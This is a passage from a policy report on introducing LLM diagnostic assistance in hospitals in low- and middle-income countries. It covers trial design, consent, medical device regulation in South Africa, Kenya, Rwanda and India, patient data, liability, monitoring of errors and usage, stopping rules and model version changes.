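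The World Bank version of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* concludes that LLM support for frontline health workers "is not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. Another version from the same month omits that sentence and instead concludes that current models can modestly improve some aspects of care, with mixed results overall. Both versions are based on outpatients and an old model, so they provide little evidence about using newer models on hospital wards. The Gates Foundation paid for much of this research and for the Kenyan trial, so it has funded some of the best evidence against adopting these tools quickly.

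The two sides disagree partly about how likely the benefit is. The Kenyan trial's adjusted estimate amounts to about 500 treatment failures prevented per 100,000 patients, but the result is also compatible with no benefit, and most treatment failures are not deaths. If the benefit is real, a delay of several years across a whole country would do considerable harm. If it isn't, early use would waste money and staff time, and could hurt some patients.

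They also differ on what the tool should be compared with. Gates seems to compare it with an overloaded health worker who has no help. A health ministry could spend the money on something else, such as more physicians. The Nigerian study cites a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved both care and patients' outcomes. No language model has comparable evidence yet, but many districts can't recruit a physician.

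Fairness can support requiring less evidence, since patients in poor countries could be the last to benefit from a useful tool, or requiring more, since they could be the first to bear the risks of an untested one. PATH warns that untested tools could add to the dangers in health systems that already have few tests and fragile referral routes. It also points out that donors and governments increasingly want evidence before they pay, so good evaluation may speed up adoption.

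A hospital can often introduce a tool and gather evidence about it at the same time. If it can equip only two wards a month, most wards will have to wait. The hospital can draw lots for the order, then compare wards that already have the tool with those still waiting, and every ward eventually gets it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits a tool that has passed its pilot. Researchers must allow for changes over time, because more wards have the tool in later months and a malaria season or a model update could distort the comparison.

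The argument for caution is stronger for inpatients, because the trials so far have taken place mainly in outpatient clinics. But tests on past records and silent tests put patients at little risk, so a hospital can start them now without settling the wider dispute.

### Testing on patients who can't go elsewhere

Patients at a public hospital may have nowhere else to go, and some may agree to a study because they fear that refusing will affect their treatment. In the Kenyan trial, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. The figures don't show whether this reflects trust in the clinic or reluctance to say no. Someone who isn't treating the patient should ask for consent and explain that care will continue whatever the answer.

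Staff can also feel pressure to take part. An intern may find it hard to refuse a head of department, so a senior colleague shouldn't ask for their consent. Vasey and colleagues recommend treating clinicians as participants in such studies, and the Kenyan trial left out 570 patients because their clinical officers had not consented.

A ward trial that excluded people too impaired to consent, as the Kenyan trial did, would leave out many of the sickest patients, who have the most to gain or lose from a diagnosis. Doctors would later use the tool on such patients without evidence of how it affects them. An ethics committee could instead allow a relative to consent, or let researchers ask patients once they recover, but these patients would need closer protection. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial,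 and researchers had to report deaths within 48 hours of learning of them.

A hospital should also agree with the supplier on what happens after the trial. If the trial succeeds but the hospital can't afford the tool, its patients will have taken a risk that benefits only patients elsewhere. The agreement should include an affordable price for several years and the right to publish the results, even if they are bad.

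### Trials under way

The most relevant registered trial is at Hospital Nacional El Salvador in San Salvador, although it doesn't involve ward patients. It tests DoctorSV, a telemedicine service whose assistant, based on Google's Gemini models, helps physicians take a history and suggests possible diagnoses. The plan is to randomly assign 180 physicians to work with or without the assistant. Patients are adults with a new digestive, respiratory or urinary illness or an eye infection. The trial is expected to end in August 2026.

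The trial switches off the assistant for physicians in the control group, so it will measure the effect of removing the tool. This may differ from the effect of introducing it, because physicians who are used to the assistant might do worse without it than physicians who never had it.

The trial's main outcome is the share of consultations in which the physician's diagnosis matches that of three experts, who read the notes without knowing which group they came from. But the assistant also helps write those notes. If it leads a physician to record only the symptoms that fit a wrong diagnosis, the experts may agree with the mistake. The trial also excludes patients who need a referral or urgent in-person care, so it will provide little evidence about the illnesses that bring people to hospital.

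PATH has started a second, smaller trial in Nigeria, according to GeekWire. Health workers without internet access can call a toll-free number and get answers from generative AI. The service could help the rural clinics that refer patients to public hospitals, but the trial, like the one in El Salvador, won't show whether diagnostic advice prevents deaths on a ward.

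## Legal duties, responsibility and monitoring in use

A hospital that introduces a diagnostic tool before anyone has shown that it saves lives has duties to its patients and often to a national regulator. The law may require approval before the tool is used. Once the tool is in use, hospital staff are most likely to notice if it starts to give bad advice.

### When software counts as a medical device

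In South Africa, Rwanda and India, software is legally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for uses such as the diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease. *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), from South Africa's health products regulator, SAHPRA, applies this definition to LLMs. A general-purpose model is not a medical device, because its developer does not intend it for medical use. It becomes one when somebody adapts it for a medical purpose, for which an instruction prompt can be enough.

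The same model can therefore be regulated in one setting and not in another. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a public chatbot is using an ordinary consumer product. If the hospital connects that model to its records and instructs it to suggest diagnoses, the resulting system probably counts as a medical device. A hospital that writes those instructions itself might even count as the manufacturer, so it should ask the regulator before it starts. The rules give hospitals an incentive not to provide a tested tool, because doing so brings more legal duties than ignoring staff's use of public chatbots on their phones.

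Under the *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), India's regulator, CDSCO, can determine a product's intended use from websites and promotional material as well as the supplier's label, so a company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosis would find it hard to call the product general-purpose. A hospital information system that only stores and transfers data is not a medical device, but it may become one if it gains a function that aids diagnosis.

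CDSCO sorts standalone software into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest):

| Patient's condition | Output leads directly to diagnosis or treatment | Output aids diagnosis or guides the next step | Output only informs about options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

A ward tool that helps to diagnose meningitis would probably be in class C. A supplier could argue that it belongs in class B because a differential diagnosis only lists options. The regulator makes the final decision, but a hospital should read the tool's intended-use statement before signing a contract. If the approval covers only "general information for clinicians", the supplier may not have had to show that the tool can diagnose patients.

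### The rules in four countries

| | Main document | What a supplier needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Notice to industry, September 2025 | An establishment licence and, for classes C and D, approval from a recognised foreign regulator or the WHO | The national regulator, which had not begun to register individual devices |
| Kenya | Guideline on medical device software, April 2026 | Proof that the software is safe and accurate | A device unit and nine outside experts |
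| Rwanda | Guidelines in force since 11 December 2025 | Marketing authorisation, and permission before any clinical trial | An internal scientific review committee |
| India | Guidance of July 2026 on rules from 2017 | A licence to manufacture or import, and approval of important changes | Central and state licensing authorities |

South Africa's requirement for foreign approval could be hard for an LLM to meet. The regulator, SAHPRA, accepts approvals from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States. It says LLMs fit poorly into medical device rules because they can answer the same question differently each time, their developers rarely disclose the training data, and no test can cover every possible answer. In September 2025, SAHPRA saw no evidence that any supplier had managed to document another company's LLM to the required standard. Suppliers who can't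 meet a requirement may ask whether the best available information would be enough.

Relying on foreign regulators saves work, but a company may have to get a tool built for South African wards approved abroad first. Deneys, a South African law firm, makes this criticism of device regulation in general. A foreign approval gives little evidence of how the tool performs in Zulu or with local diseases, and SAHPRA can ask for further evidence on local patients.

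The status of Kenya's rules is unclear. The Star (2026) reported on 22 April that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published its guideline the week before. Ouma (2026) called it a draft in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, and in May Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* that the board was still drafting rules for AI. These reports may concern different documents. A Kenyan hospital should ask the board which text is in force and whether it covers tools already in use.

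Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) cover both models that stay fixed and models that continue to learn. A clinical trial requires clearance from the national ethics committee, local insurance for participants and an entry in a recognised trial registry. A hospital planning the kind of trial described in the previous section should allow time for all three.

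India's guidance became final on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). The guidance describes how the regulator already applies the 2017 rules and adds no new controls.

It is harder to establish which of these countries can enforce their rules. Kenya has published the most about its staff. Ireri and Omondi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*, describe the nine-member committee, which assesses technical files and clinical trials. The board's head of medical devices told The Star that it can verify software and is hiring more experts, but this is the regulator's own assessment. Nine people who also cover every other kind of device can't examine many LLMs in depth. India has the most detailed procedures of the four, but they don't show how many staff can assess a language model. South Africa's regulator says it is still building its capacity.

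A hospital in any of these countries should therefore treat approval as a minimum, because no regulator is likely to test the tool on that hospital's records or visit the ward afterwards.

### Patient data

The first safeguard is to send less patient data. Removing names and identity numbers, as Penda's software does, is not enough, because other details can still identify a patient. In the invented hospital with 60,000 admissions a year, or about 164 a day, admission date, age and sex would single out about 31% of patients if ages were spread evenly over 70 years. Adding the patient's ward would raise that to about 75% if there were four equally busy wards.

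The model needs the patient's age but rarely the calendar date, so the software can replace "admitted 3 March" with "day 1". Names in free text are harder to remove, since a nurse may have written "brought in by her brother Joseph, a teacher". Before launch, somebody should read 100 outgoing records as the supplier would receive them. Even if none of them contains a name, up to 3% of all records could still contain one.

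A patient record may still fall under data protection law after the name is removed. Many laws treat it as personal data if the hospital keeps a code that links it to the patient. SAHPRA requires suppliers to comply with South Africa's data protection act, to remove or mask identities where appropriate, and to obtain informed consent where the law requires it.

National law determines whether a hospital needs separate consent to use a diagnostic tool, since many laws allow it to process data to treat the patient. The hospital should still tell patients, in a language they understand, that a company's software will process their notes. Using the data for research and using it to train the supplier's models are separate purposes from treatment, and each needs its own permission.

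Sending data abroad may be the largest legal obstacle. According to The Star, Kenya's regulator wants developers to show that data will stay in Kenya and won't be shared with third parties. Read literally, this would rule out most commercial models, which run on their suppliers' servers in other countries. A supplier might argue that its servers process the text without storing it, but many keep logs for a time. The hospital should get the regulator's answer in writing. Running a model on a hospital or national server would avoid the problem, although the open models tested so far were much weaker in Swahili and Zulu.

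The same regulator wants developers to train their models on Kenyan data. This is reasonable because models perform poorly with local languages and diseases, but the data have to come from Kenyan patients, so suppliers will probably ask hospitals for their records. The safest contract forbids any reuse of patient data by default, states how long the supplier keeps each request and who can read it, and requires prompt notice of a breach. If the hospital later wants to contribute to training, it can make a separate agreement after an ethics review and ask for something in return, such as a lower price.

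### Who answers for a harmful recommendation

Device rules mostly cover licences and safety reports. Whether a patient receives compensation, and from whom, depends on each country's law on negligence, employment and defective products. Suppose that a patient dies of meningitis after the ward treated her for malaria. The general pattern would probably look like this, though a hospital needs advice from a local lawyer:

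| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The tool suggested meningitis, but the clinician ignored it and a recorded stiff neck | The clinician, and the hospital as employer |
| The tool left out meningitis, and nobody examined the neck | The clinician and the hospital; perhaps the supplier, if it knew of the fault |
| The hospital's own checks had shown that the tool missed meningitis, but it kept the tool on | The hospital |
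| The supplier changed the model without notice, and the new version missed meningitis | The supplier, if the hospital can prove the change |
| The ministry ordered hospitals to use the tool but paid for no checks | The ministry, at least politically |

In many countries the state pays when a public hospital is negligent, so the ministry may bear the cost of a supplier's mistake. Recovering that money could be difficult because software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid. The invented hospital with the cheapest model pays only $1,200 a year. A hospital should ask for a higher liability limit and proof of insurance. It also needs to keep every request, answer and model version, because it can't prove what the tool recommended without them.

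Suppliers' terms commonly state that the clinician remains responsible for every decision. This is only partly fair, because a clinician can be expected to examine a patient with a fever but not to know that an overnight update made the model worse. Automation bias also affects trained and careful people. A hospital could promise in a written policy to support staff who use the tool as instructed and record their reasons for accepting or rejecting its advice.

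One proposal for South Africa is strict liability with compulsory insurance, under which a patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. That would help patients, who have no way to investigate a model, but it might also raise prices or lead suppliers to avoid small markets.

### Chatbots that nobody approved

None of these protections applies when a clinician privately consults a public chatbot. PATH reports that more than half of clinicians in well-resourced health systems now say they use AI tools, but that much less is known about clinicians in LMICs. There are no survey figures on unapproved use in LMIC hospitals, so it is unclear whether it is more or less common there than in well-resourced systems.

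A ban may do little to stop hospital staff from using chatbots. Hadar (2026) reports in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* that Israel's health ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on government hospital networks in June 2026, but doctors could still use their own phones and laptops. One doctor told Hadar that he carries a laptop everywhere because the hospital blocks so many websites, although he uses chatbots for presentations and grant applications rather than for diagnosis.

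Shahar Shelly, director of neurology at Rambam hospital in Haifa, told Hadar that the block protects the network against a direct attack. But it doesn't stop a doctor from uploading patient details by phone, and it moves the most sensitive use to where the hospital can't see it. Shelly also leads development of Rambam's own AI tool and so has an interest in approved alternatives. The argument is still sound, and it probably applies even more where staff already rely on their own phones.

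A hospital can estimate unapproved use without asking anyone to confess. In an anonymous survey, each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they entered patient details into a public chatbot in the past month. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but about half of all staff will say it because of the coin. If 65% of 200 staff answer "yes", the estimate is:

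(65% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 30%

The true share would probably be between 17% and 43%, which is imprecise but enough to show whether the hospital has a large problem. The best response is likely to be to provide an approved tool that works well and set a short rule for all other tools: staff should not enter names, dates, photographs or file numbers into a public chatbot, or base treatment only on its answer.

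### A weekly check that costs $2,600 a year

SAHPRA expects manufacturers to check samples of cases against the correct diagnosis, but often only the hospital knows what happened to the patient. The budget for the invented hospital already includes time for a senior clinician to check 20 answers a week. At ten minutes each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes and costs $50 at $15 an hour.

1. **Draw the sample at random.** Include answers that nobody opened, "no alert" results and requests that failed. Complaints alone would miss the errors that no one noticed.
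2. **Read the file first.** The clinician writes down a diagnosis, then looks at the tool's answer. Someone other than the person who introduced the tool should do this.
3. **Count severe errors.** A severe error is an answer that could cause death or lasting injury if the team followed it, including one that leaves out a dangerous condition. Record separately whether the team did follow it.
4. **Count use and overrides.** Software can report how many answers staff opened, by ward and time of day. When staff reject an important suggestion, one tap can record why.
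5. **Compare groups.** Report children, pregnant women, patients with incomplete records and patients interviewed in each main language separately.

Estimating the rate of severe errors for a small patient group takes a long time. A group that makes up 10% of admissions contributes only two answers a week, or 104 a year. If 5 of those contain severe errors, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. The hospital could review a few extra cases from small groups each week and leave them out of the overall rate.

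A very low override rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that staff have stopped checking it, and a high rate could mean that the advice is poor or that there are too many alerts. The weekly sample helps to distinguish these explanations because it shows whether staff reject bad answers more often than good ones.

Staff also need a way to report problems between samples, such as one telephone number that works at night. Whoever takes the report should save the request to the model, its answer and the model version on the same day, and be able to switch the tool off. Staff should report near misses too. SAHPRA wants manufacturers to encourage reports of erratic behaviour even if no one was harmed.

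The hospital then has to report the incident to the supplier, which is usually legally required to inform the regulator. In South Africa, SAHPRA's *Contact Details for Guideline SAHPGL-MD-03 Medical Device Vigilance* (2025) gives licence holders an email address for reporting incidents. In India, the licence holder must report malfunctions that contribute to death or serious injury, and can also use the national programme for device safety. Kenya's *Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* provide for an electronic reporting system run by the Pharmacy and Poisons Board. A hospital should put the right contact on its incident form before the model goes into use.

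### An emergency department where use fell by half

A pilot published in *Nature Medicine* shows why a hospital should track how often doctors use an AI tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which tested Shaked, a system that combines several LLMs, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. One of two parallel units had access to Shaked, and the study covered 1,138 patients in total.

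Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study, even though experts had judged 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

The odds that a doctor would open Shaked fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). For a doctor who uses it for 70% of patients at the start of a shift, use would fall to about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight. Doctors were more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation.

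Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That fits the pattern within shifts, but it doesn't explain why use fell from week to week, unless the later shifts were longer or busier. Doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or decided that they learned little from it. A hospital that sees a similar fall should ask its staff why before redesigning anything.

The safety results also provide limited reassurance. With one inappropriate answer in 100, the true rate could be about 5%. And if doctors leave most answers unopened, the absence of harm is weak evidence that following the answers would be safe.

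American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) describes a system with the same name as the one in the pilot, developed under Shelly at the Haifa hospital, so the pilot almost certainly took place in Israel. American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* reports larger claims the developers have made since then, that the system has cut admission time by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The system may have improved since the pilot, but the controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the developers' statements.

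Israel is a high-income country, and Rambam has specialists and scanners that many public hospitals lack. Clinicians with less support might value the advice more, but they may also work longer shifts with more patients, which could make use fall faster. Low use also raises the cost of each answer read. If a tool costs $2 per admission and staff open 30% of its answers, each answer they read costs about $6.70.

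### A stopping rule, worked through

Before a hospital invests money and reputation in the tool, it should decide what would make it switch the tool off. This example is for the invented hospital, and all its thresholds are assumptions.

Tests before launch found severe errors in 5% of answers, and the hospital accepted that rate because the ward's own diagnoses were worse. The senior clinician reads 20 answers a week, or 80 in each four-week block. The hospital pauses the tool as soon as the clinician finds a ninth answer with a severe error within a block. It also pauses the tool on the same day if the tool may have contributed to a death or lasting injury.

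At the accepted rate, 4 severe errors per block are normal. The table shows how often the rule would stop the tool:

| True rate of severe errors | Chance of a pause in one block | Chance of a pause within three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as accepted) | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 15% | 87% | More than 99% |

The hospital would have about a one in five chance of an unnecessary pause each year, which seems acceptable. A lower limit of 8 errors would catch problems sooner but raise that chance to almost one in two.

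However, the rule is slow to detect a rise in errors. About 4,600 patients are admitted in four weeks, so if the severe error rate jumped from 5% to 15%, the tool could produce about 460 extra severe errors before the block ended. Reading 40 answers a week would halve the delay but double the work. Checking for changes to the model, the most likely cause of a sudden jump, would take less work.

The hospital should also set conditions for ending a pause. Two clinicians who did not take part in the weekly check could review the errors, and staff would use the tool again only after the fault is fixed and the original test cases give acceptable results. During the pause, staff would follow the plan they practise for outages.

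### What can change overnight

The hospital's software specifies a model by name. If that name means "the latest version", the supplier can replace the model at any time with no visible change on the ward. The new model may be better on average but worse on tuberculosis, or it may fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed. Changes to the supplier's safety filters or the hospital's own instructions can have similar effects.

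A hospital can first protect itself by requesting a dated version of the model, where the supplier offers one. SAHPRA advises suppliers to lock the version at approval and update it only through a controlled process. Suppliers must not make significant changes without telling the regulator, although they can fix minor bugs themselves. CDSCO requires validation and approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. It also expects manufacturers to keep a list of the software components in each product. A hospital that buys through a local firm should ask for that list to see whose model the tool uses.

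The second protection is an automatic nightly test. The software could send the model the same 20 invented or fully anonymised cases and compare each first diagnosis with the usual one. At 2 to 50 cents a case, this would cost between about $150 and $3,650 a year. Some answers will vary even if the model has not changed, so the hospital should first run the test for a few weeks to learn how many usually differ. If one answer in 20 usually differs, an alarm set at five or more different answers would go off by chance about once a year. If an update changed 30% of first diagnoses, the alarm would have about a three in four chance of going off on the first night.

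An alarm shows only that something has changed, so a clinician has to read the new answers to judge whether they are worse. For a planned update, comparing the old and new versions on the 300 current files, as described in the previous section, is more informative. The hospital should also run the old version twice on those files. If the two runs give different answers for 5% of the files, a new version that differs from the old one in 6% has hardly changed.

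The nightly test uses fixed cases, so it can't reveal problems that come from the patients or the records. Rwanda FDA calls it "algorithm drift" when performance gets worse as the data change. For example, a new laboratory machine might report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units, so a normal result of 1.0 becomes 88. The nightly test would still pass because its cases use the old units, while patients with healthy kidneys might start to receive warnings of kidney failure. The weekly sample of real patients could catch this, and a laboratory manager who knows to do so could warn the person in charge of the tool before the machine changes.
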